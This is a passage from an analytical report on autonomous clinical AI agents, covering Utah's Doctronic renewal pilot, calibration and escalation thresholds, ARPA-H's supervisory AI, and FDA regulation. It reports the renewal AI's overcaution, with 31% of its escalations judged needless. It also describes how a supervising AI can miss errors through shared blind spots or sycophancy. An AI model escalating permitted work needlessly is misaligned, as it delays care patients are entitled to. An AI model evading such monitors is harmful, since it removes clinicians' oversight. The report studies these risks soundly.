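4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness and laboratory tests.
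5. The AI approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. Patients can ask for a human at any point and can renew a drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician.

### The three phases

Published accounts of the phases conflict. Fortune's description at the launch had physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each category of drug and then a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for phase two. The agreement is the better authority, and it provides for a good deal more review in phase two:

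| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted on it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

The sample therefore belongs to phase three. The Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first two phases the same way.

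The agreement's first phase, however, is weaker than in Fortune's version, because it requires physicians to approve renewals for 250 patients in total. Requiring 250 renewals in each of the nine drug categories would have meant 2,250. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug and the requests were spread evenly, physicians would see each drug about 1.3 times before the AI began acting alone. In practice, they would see common drugs more often and would not see some drugs at all.

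Phase two is already autonomous in the sense that matters most for safety, because prescriptions go to the pharmacy before a physician reviews them. A physician who finds a mistake can telephone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug. The largest increase in authority therefore comes with the move from phase one to phase two, not when physicians start to check only a sample.

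The agreement also sets no numerical threshold for moving to the next phase. It lists measures for each phase, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but state officials decide when the results are good enough. They can keep the system in phase one for longer than 250 patients if they have doubts, but outsiders can't check whether the system passed. The AI's approval rate has little to do with safety, since a system that approved requests too readily would score well on it.

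The agreement also does not require a new model to repeat a phase. The system's clinical guidelines and safety settings are expected to be updated regularly, but the agreement does not specify how many supervised cases a changed system needs.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all of them from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. Physicians reviewed both groups:

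- They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
- A second physician then looked at that 9%. In 97% of the recommended renewals, either the first or the second physician found renewal appropriate.
- They considered 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious and agreed with the other 69%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, the first physician questioned 16 of them, and about five remained in doubt after the second look.

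The results contain some good evidence that Doctronic's system did more than approve every request. Physicians would presumably have renewed about 74% of all requests immediately, counting the recommendations they approved and the escalations they thought unnecessary, so a system that approved everything would have matched their decisions about 74% of the time. If all the escalations were clinical, Doctronic's system matched them about 85% of the time.

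The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. Suppose second physicians had checked all the recommended renewals and were as strict as the first on average. Each would have questioned 9%, and both would have questioned the same 3%. At least one would have questioned 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have approved only 85%.

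According to the State of Utah's slides, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The same assumption gives a similar result, since two physicians would agree on 88% of the recommended renewals. But their kappa would be only about 0.27, so matching that level of agreement is not a demanding standard.

All of these figures depend on the information the AI had gathered, and the reviewers seem to have complained most often that it gathered too little. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, which makes agreement more likely.

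About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying minor-to-moderate risk at most. These findings are reassuring, but a physician had approved every renewal, so they show little about what the AI would do alone. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately misuse the system, though the state considers these unlikely to harm ordinary users.

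The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits either, because it had left most outcome measures for the later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked that the system was available at any hour and in several languages.

State officials and the company reacted differently to the finding that the AI was too cautious. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and said officials "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but a retuned system would also approve some requests that did need a physician's review, and the five-month results would not show how many.

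### The medical board asks for a suspension

In an April 2026 letter, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also objected to treating renewals as routine, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient each time because otherwise people can stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

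The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. They pointed out that the AI assesses each patient before a renewal and that a physician approves every renewal in phase one. They also offered to review the data with the board.

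This is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, because a physician was still making the decisions, but it does not address the board's medical objection, which applies mainly to the later phases. The state has since changed its consultation practice by setting up a joint working group with the board. New proposals go to the board's AI working group and to outside evaluators, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

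### Renewing without the patient's record

The state examined the medical objection more closely in its May memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but not laboratory results, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. For the 81-year-old woman on apixaban, it would show her prescriptions but not her creatinine of 1.6, or her ibuprofen if she bought it without a prescription.

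The Utah Department of Commerce argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little review of recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. But the memorandum concedes that these comparisons are not a full defence, because a doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment.

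The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth appointment. It decided this would exclude too many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both and record the reason whenever a patient declines. One of its arguments was that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most.

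That argument doesn't hold for blood thinners, and the same memorandum proposes much stricter rules for them. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about:

- signs of bleeding, including black stools, blood in the urine and unusual bruising
- neurological symptoms that could mean bleeding in the brain
- new use of aspirin or of painkillers such as ibuprofen
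- recent or planned invasive procedures

Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. At about day 90, the patient would have to see a physician, who would reassess kidney function and whether the drug was still needed. A physician would then review the case twice a year, and the AI could not release a renewal without current lab values on file.

These rules would probably have caught both dangerous renewals in the earlier examples. The man would have had to answer a question about black stools, and the woman's kidney result would have been on file. The rules would also give the agent much less autonomy, and they are hard to reconcile with voluntary record sharing. A patient on apixaban who declined to share a record would have to supply the laboratory results some other way or go without the service. The proposal also omits ticagrelor, which is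 on the drug list and increases bleeding.

The memorandum recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and others of its class from the list. In later slides, the State of Utah reports that one drug has come off the list and that the process for "certain drugs" is clearer, but it does not confirm that all the rules for blood thinners are in force.

### Who checks, and how far the pilots spread

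In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and consistency with established standards of medical practice. The state's reply to the board partly addresses this, since physicians oversee every phase. But in phase three their oversight falls to a monthly sample of 5–10%, and the pilot is meant to test whether that is enough.

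Oversight at the state level has also drawn criticism. ABC News reported in July that none of the five specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor, though the state's slides list a wider advisory group that includes several clinicians. The state has also begun an independent review, with outside validation of Doctronic's reported data. This is the most useful of its responses, because so far the company's own physicians have graded its product. The review would be more informative if the outside physicians graded a random sample of all cases without seeing the AI's decision or the first reviewer's.

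Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, is a more sympathetic critic. In her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards and considers most of the drugs low-risk. She thinks the contract is unclear about the company's responsibility for injuries, which the state has since tried to clarify. She also warns of "scope creep". Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, its developer may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny, and one approval can quickly lead to many more. Mello is now on the state's advisory group.

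Her second warning has proved accurate. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* notes that Utah soon allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state authorised another three-stage pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI issues initial prescriptions. About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state prepared its slides. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe.

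Utah defends its approach by saying that each company needs its own agreement and review, and that an agreement is not an endorsement. Separate reviews do prevent one approval from covering a new use that nobody has reviewed. But staged authority is meant to use evidence from a narrow task to decide whether to allow a wider one, and Utah authorised the wider tasks without any published results from renewals that the AI had issued alone.

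Bressman objects that no common standard exists for any of these decisions. Utah lists licensing as an option, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Until a licensing scheme exists, the state and the company negotiate the safeguards for each pilot.

### The pilot in December 2026

Doctronic's pilot has moved more slowly than the company expected. About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, in which a physician must approve each renewal. In July, Doctronic hoped to switch soon to fully automated renewals, and its website told patients that a human physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal".

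In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed the pilot as one of four AI pilots in the state, alongside those of Legion, Nolla and August AI. The 12-month agreement was due to end on 24 October but allows one extension of up to a year. Public documents do not make clear whether the state granted it. In early December there was also no public sign that the pilot had entered phase two or that the independent review had reported. The published results all come from a period when physicians approved every renewal, so on the autonomy scale they are evidence about a system at A1, which drafts for sign-off, not one at A3.

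## Escalation to clinicians and monitoring after release

The sixth premise is that the agent and its setting will stay as they were in testing, or that someone will catch any changes. A trial cannot establish this, because the changes happen after it ends. Developers rely on escalating cases to clinicians when the agent's confidence is low, and on monitoring by people or a second AI system.

### Acting only above a threshold

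A common rule for escalation uses the agent's confidence, c, which is its estimate of the chance that its decision is right. The agent acts if c is at least some threshold t and otherwise hands the case to a clinician. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule by weighing the cost of an error against the cost of declining to decide. If a wrong renewal costs L and a handover costs H, acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)L. The agent should therefore act only if

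(1 − c)L ≤ H, which means c ≥ 1 − H/L

If a wrong renewal of apixaban is 100 times as bad as a handover to a clinician, the threshold t is 0.99. For an allergy tablet, the ratio might be 10, which gives a threshold of 0.90.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the agent is right in 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence.

Suppose a calibrated agent handles 1,000 renewals (the figures here are invented). It is 99% confident in 600 of its decisions, 95% in 200, 90% in 100 and 70% in the last 100. It therefore gets 6, 10, 10 and 30 wrong, respectively.

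| Threshold | Share handed over | Decisions acted on | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 900 | 26 | 2.9% |
| 0.93 | 20% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 0.97 | 40% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

Escalating the first 10% of cases to clinicians removes 30 errors, but escalating the next 30% removes only 20. Doctronic's system in Utah escalated 28% of requests, so a clinic could plausibly have to handle a similar share.

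Calibration is not enough, because confidence also has to be higher for right decisions than for wrong ones. An agent that was 94.4% confident in every one of these decisions would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would stop either all of them or none. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) gives an extreme example of a model that has neither property. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 80% of a set of questions about medical images correctly, with an average confidence of 100%, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

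The share of questions a model can answer at a given error rate can depend heavily on how developers obtain its confidence figure. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested small models on non-medical questions. With a score based on the probability of the words in each answer, Qwen-7B could answer fewer than 1% of a set of science questions at a 10% error rate. When the score came from the model checking its own answers, it could answer 46%. The gain was much smaller on another set of questions, so developers need to test the method on the agent's own task.

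### How well calibrated medical models are

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and had them state their confidence. They then removed the right answer from each question and added the option "insufficient information". These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence | Chose "insufficient information" when the right answer was missing |
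|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 22% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% |

GPT-5 was by far the best calibrated, which suggests that calibration may be improving in newer models. But when no option was right, it declined to answer half as often as the older GPT-4o.

GPT-5's confidence was more informative than its choices. When the right answer was missing, its average confidence fell to 69%, and it was wrong with more than 80% confidence on only 19% of questions. An 80% confidence threshold would have stopped about three quarters of those wrong answers, which is a good reason to put the threshold in separate software instead of telling the model to escalate when unsure. But the same threshold would probably have stopped many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on the ordinary questions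 was only 81%.

Other studies have also found that models often answer when they should abstain. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) reports that five leading models still picked an answer to 55–81% of questions from one medical examination after the correct option was removed. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden.

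Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem, since a model could take them as asking for the least bad option. On open-ended HealthBench questions, Handler and colleagues judged an average of 30% of the models' answers inappropriate. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that giving models an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or more advanced prompting.

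Good average calibration can hide a dangerous group of patients. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and n is the total. Suppose the renewal agent is 98% confident in each of 1,000 decisions. It is right in 98% of the 950 that concern patients with healthy kidneys but in only 80% of the 50 that concern patients with failing kidneys. The calibration error is only 0.9 percentage points, yet a threshold of 0.97 would let the agent act on all 50 decisions for patients with failing kidneys, including the ten that are wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research showing that such uneven calibration can make abstention harmful for under-represented conditions. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that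 the reliability of models' uncertainty varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question. A clinic should therefore check calibration separately for each drug and each high-risk group.

An unsure agent can also ask another question before it escalates. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three recent models on 50 synthetic cases, each at four stages of completeness. At each stage, a model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations.

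Yang and Wu found that giving Qwen 3.8 the option to ask for more facts did not clearly improve its diagnoses. With the option, Qwen avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it had made without it, but no longer reached 43 of the 105 right ones. It also made new errors, so its overall rate of wrong diagnoses changed by only one percentage point. The facts it asked for were not clearly more useful than facts picked at random. The data set does not record when a model should have deferred, so the study shows how the models' behavior differs but not which model escalates best.

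### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

An agent can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). Aleatoric uncertainty arises, for example, when a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation wants to restart apixaban two months after a stomach bleed. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of another bleed, and good doctors could disagree about restarting it even if they had more data.

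Another patient has just started a newly licensed drug that raises blood levels of apixaban. The drug was not in the training data for the agent's model, and the interaction database does not list it yet. The interaction check therefore finds nothing, and the case looks like an ordinary renewal.

Unfamiliar cases are harder for an agent to detect than ambiguous ones. It can learn that a type of case is ambiguous from training data in which similar cases ended in different decisions. It has no data on a type of case it has never seen, so it may treat the case as if it were the most similar familiar one and be very confident. Evaluators also cannot measure the agent's calibration on types of cases missing from their test.

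Developers can compare the outputs of several models, or several versions of one, and have the agent escalate to a clinician when they disagree. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compares versions of a prompt from successive rounds of learning. But versions that all lack the same knowledge may agree on a wrong answer. For the new drug, it would be more dependable to require the agent to escalate whenever the patient takes a medicine that the interaction database does not contain.

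The clinician who receives the case also needs to know whether the agent is uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. LaRocco and colleagues propose that the agent show the competing options in an ambiguous case and give no recommendation in an unfamiliar one. The clinicians they surveyed also favoured this distinction. In an unfamiliar case, the agent has no sound basis for a recommendation, but automation bias could lead the clinician to follow one if it were given.

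### ADVOCATE: agents for heart failure and an AI to supervise them

Escalation depends on the agent detecting that something is wrong. A supervisory AI is a second system that monitors the agent and flags or stops unsafe actions, including those in which the agent has high confidence. The US government is funding one through ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). The programme aims to produce the first clinical AI agent with FDA authorisation, starting with heart failure. Patients with this condition need several drugs. Doctors raise the doses over months while checking kidney function and blood pressure (Hodson, 2026, *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*).

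ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026. The four-year programme has a budget of $62.7 million, of which up to $33.7 million is for the first year.

| Role | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent for patients | Atman Health | A voice assistant that picks the most useful questions, with a separate engine for clinical decisions |
| Agent for patients | Tempus AI | An extension of its Olivia health app, with deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
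| Agent for patients | UpDoc | A conversational agent whose every proposed action must pass rules written by clinicians |
| Supervisory AI | Stanford University | A three-stage system that checks the agents' work and gives reasons |
| Trial site | Duke University | Tests in five health systems and at rural sites |
| Trial site | Kaiser Permanente | Silent and randomised trials, with deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |
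| Outside evaluator | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Independent assessment of technical performance and patient outcomes |

In two of the three agents, the language model does not make clinical decisions. Hodson reports that Atman's model reads records and talks to patients, while a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the decisions. UpDoc has an award worth up to $9.2 million and partners including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) lists the five health systems in its consortium as Duke, Ohio State, Baylor Scott & White, Ochsner and MedStar-Georgetown.

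Stanford's supervisor uses more computing power at each stage. It filters for outliers, then applies rules, then has an auditing agent research the case and give a reason for its verdict on each claim. This keeps costs down, and the outlier filter might catch some unfamiliar cases. But if only the cases flagged at one stage reach the next, a wrong renewal that looks typical could pass without an audit.

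ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), sets out a 39-month schedule. An outside evaluator tests the agents on synthetic patients from month 9 and compares them with cardiologists from month 21. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round of testing. In the last 15 months, health systems randomise patients to the agent or to usual care and count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events.

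The developers of the patient-facing agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, which means by about September 2028 and before the large randomised comparison has results. Atman plans to run a silent trial at one hospital before it applies.

ARPA-H wants the agents' rate of serious errors to be below 5% in the first evaluation and below 3% in the second. If that means 3% of actions, an agent that met the second target could still make almost 300 serious errors in 10,000 actions, so safety would depend heavily on the supervisor. ARPA-H says it wants the supervisor to end the need for clinicians to approve each output. The programme's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, considers the supervisor harder to build than the agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

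### What the alarms are worth

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful errors. Its supervisor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the safe actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe actions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms (about 18%) are right. Reviewing them is still an efficient use of clinicians' time, because a random sample of 1,000 actions would contain only about five errors. But clinicians who see four false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them. If they wrongly dismissed a third of the real alarms, they would stop 30 errors instead of 45.

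The alarms also become less reliable as the agent improves, even if the supervisor stays the same. If the agent made only five harmful errors in 10,000 actions, the supervisor would catch four or five of them and still raise about 200 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Clinicians would have even more reason to ignore the alarms.

Overall accuracy is also a poor target for the supervisor. In the example, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 99.5% of the time but miss every error. ARPA-H requires the supervisor to score above 95% on its "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent", but sets no separate limits for missed errors and false alarms.

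### Shared blind spots

The main objection to supervisory AI is that the agent and the supervisor may fail on the same cases. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from a weakness they share, such as trusting an outdated creatinine result. If the supervisor catches none of those and 90% of the other 30, it misses 23 errors instead of five. Tests with planted errors would not reveal this unless the evaluators had thought of the shared weakness.

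*The Feed* (2026), a newsletter on health technology, describes the use of an AI supervisor to check an AI agent's decisions as "AI grading AI". It adds that the supervisor will treat the patient's record as true, although other AI systems may have written the notes and chosen the diagnosis codes. If a note were wrong, a supervisor that checked the agent's decision against it would find that the two agreed.

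ARPA-H anticipated part of this objection. It requires the supervisor to be developed and trained separately from the agent, partly to prevent "AI sycophancy", in which one system agrees too readily with the other. However, it also excludes proposals to build a new foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which such a system is based. The agent and its supervisor could therefore start from the same commercial model, or from two models trained on much the same text. Even different models can share a weakness, as in the experiment by Klang and colleagues.

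Rules are a stronger safeguard because a program that compares two record numbers does not share a language model's weaknesses. Stanford's second stage and the decision rules of Atman and UpDoc all have this advantage. But a rule covers only the errors its designers foresaw, and it can still give a wrong result if an entry in the record is false.

Information from outside both systems is the best protection. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to track clinical outcomes, and a hospital admission for bleeding is evidence regardless of who wrote the earlier notes. Clinicians can also check a random sample of the actions that the supervisor did not flag. In the original example, they would find one missed error in about 1,950 such actions, or one in about 425 if the two systems shared the weakness. Both numbers are large, so a small clinic would have to pool its checks with other clinics.

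### Drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes an agent less reliable than it was in testing. It can come from the patients, the data or the agent itself. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that deferral methods fit their scores to data that resemble the intended setting, and that their decisions shift when the mix of cases changes. Suppose that, in testing, 2 in 100 patients who said they felt tired were bleeding, so the agent was rightly 98% confident in renewing their prescriptions. In a clinic with older patients, where 10 in 100 such patients are bleeding, the agent would still be 98% confident but right only 90% of the time.

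A clinic can look for drift by tracking how often the agent escalates. If the agent handles 1,000 renewals a week and normally escalates 28% of them, chance alone would nearly always keep the weekly number of escalations between about 237 and 323, so a fall to 200 would need an explanation.

Some dangerous changes affect the number of escalations too little to be noticed. If the laboratory renames its creatinine test and the agent stops detecting new kidney problems, escalations might fall by only ten a week. It would be better to track the age of the creatinine results the agent uses, which would rise steadily from the day of the change. LaRocco and colleagues recommend tracking the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because a rise in their total could come from either a deteriorating agent or a run of hard cases.

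Clinicians also have to keep checking some of the cases the agent was confident about, because the escalated cases show only whether the agent was right to be unsure.

### Testing again after an update

Updates weaken earlier evidence about the agent's decisions and can also invalidate its confidence threshold for handing cases to clinicians. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the examination questions, but its average confidence was ten points lower. With a threshold chosen for one model, the other could hand over far too many or too few cases. After each change of model, the developer should measure calibration again and reset the threshold before the agent acts alone.

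The supervisor needs new tests too, even if nobody has changed it. Its 90% catch rate was measured on the old agent's errors, and the new agent may make different ones.

Agents that keep learning make this harder. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, expect agents to refine their behaviour using clinicians' overrides and patients' outcomes. ARPA-H wants both the agent and the supervisor to learn from clinicians' feedback, and it expects updates during the randomised studies. This could correct faults quickly, but the two systems may also become more alike if they learn from the same clinicians. It would be safer to collect feedback continuously but release the resulting updates in numbered versions, each tested on stored cases first.

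### Reporting incidents and stopping the agent

In the example, 45 of the supervisor's alarms are near misses, and five harmful errors get through. The agent's software can record each near miss automatically, with the version, the trajectory, the agent's confidence and the supervisor's verdict. It cannot record an error that no one recognised, so the clinic still has to follow up its patients.

Reports are most useful when they reach everyone who runs the same version, because a fault at one clinic may also exist at the others. ARPA-H requires the supervisor to keep full logs, send de-identified data to regulators and have a procedure for handling problems quickly.

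It also proposes that the supervisor be able to halt the agent. If the agent's clinical reasoning gets worse, the supervisor should trigger a "hard-stop analysis" and switch the agent to a safe mode.

Halting a renewal agent can harm patients, because those who run out of apixaban lose their protection against strokes, often within a day or two. If a clinic group receives 5,000 requests a month and the agent handles 72% of them alone, a halt would give clinicians 3,600 more renewals a month. The group therefore needs spare staff, or a plan for short emergency supplies of medication, before it releases the agent. If a fault affects only one drug or clinic, the group could also halt the agent for that drug or clinic alone.

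Clinicians at the site should be able to stop the agent without the developer's permission, because the developer loses money when it stops. Before anyone restarts it, a person should have to explain what went wrong and show that the repaired version handles the cases that led to the halt.

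## Who may authorise an agent, and who answers for harm

Before a clinic starts using the blood-thinner agent, somebody with legal authority has to permit it to prescribe. If the agent then harms a patient, a court or an insurer may have to decide who pays. The permission does not settle that question, just as a licensed doctor can still lose a malpractice case and a device that a regulator has cleared can still be defective.

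### Two sets of rules in the United States

The FDA, a federal agency, regulates medical devices, including most software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The states, not the FDA, regulate the practice of medicine, and they decide through licensing who may diagnose and prescribe. A renewal agent falls under both the FDA and the states because it is software that makes a treatment decision and it also issues a prescription, which the law allows only licensed professionals to do.

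State authorisation and FDA clearance cannot replace each other. A state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law, and FDA clearance would not make software a licensed prescriber in any state.

Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine and therefore falls under state authority. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that the Utah system meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance documents. Doctronic said it had not communicated with the FDA at that point. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in July 2026, Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission.

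The argument that the agent is a device seems stronger, because the definition depends on what a product is intended to do, regardless of who did that work before. But if any medical task becomes a device function once software performs it, the FDA could end up supervising much of what doctors do. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

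Only the government can enforce the device rules, so patients and medical boards cannot force a decision. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article saying that Doctronic's chatbot "should probably be considered a device", but that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts.

### The guidance on decision-support software

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the January guidance on this exclusion, explains how the agency interprets it. Software has to meet all four criteria:

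| Criterion | Tool that advises a doctor on renewals | Agent that renews alone |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Meets it | Meets it, if it reads only reported results |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Meets it | Doubtful, because it also issues prescriptions |
| Supports or advises a health professional | Meets it | Fails, because no professional receives the advice |
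| Lets the professional review the basis for the advice independently | Meets it, if it shows its sources and reasons | Fails |

The renewal agent therefore cannot use the exclusion. The guidance adds that the FDA's existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients.

The revision did relax the rules for tools that advise doctors. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that the FDA will no longer object to a tool that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The 2022 version seemed to require a list of options. However, the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", and the guidance does not mention AI. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products whose regulatory treatment remains unclear.

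These rules give developers a reason to keep a doctor's signature in the workflow, because it may fully exempt a renewal tool that would otherwise probably be regulated as a device. The law assumes that the doctor reviews the basis for the recommendation, but a doctor with a long queue may accept the recommendation without checking.

### The FDA's position on autonomous chatbots

The FDA has no settled policy on AI systems that prescribe. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that the agency plans a hands-off approach to them for now and that a spokesperson said the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots.

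In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

The paper grades a product on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. In the paper's example, described in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a product that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, though both take action.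 An agent that renews apixaban prescriptions on its own would be at the top of the first axis and fairly high on the second.

For evidence, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on medical training. Developers would first test the finished product on benchmarks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that these might cover. One counts unnecessary escalation as a failure as well as missed emergencies. Another, for agents, asks whether the system stops for a human before an irreversible action. Developers would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways:

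1. running the product on past patient data
2. a silent trial
3. consultations with trained actors
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA's discussion paper does not specify what kind of evidence each type of product would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that the FDA's paper does not address which functions count as devices in the first place. The developer of the blood-thinner agent could not tell from the FDA's paper whether a silent trial would be enough evidence.

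The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release measures one version at one time, while monitoring continues as the product changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

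The trade makes sense for an allergy tablet but is riskier for a blood thinner, because monitoring finds a wrong dose only after the pharmacy has the prescription. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that FDA advisers hesitated to recommend a hypothetical therapy chatbot for people at risk of severe depression or suicide unless a clinician oversaw it.

The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. After its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the FDA took two years to publish an action plan and several more to issue the main guidance.

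### What the FDA has cleared so far

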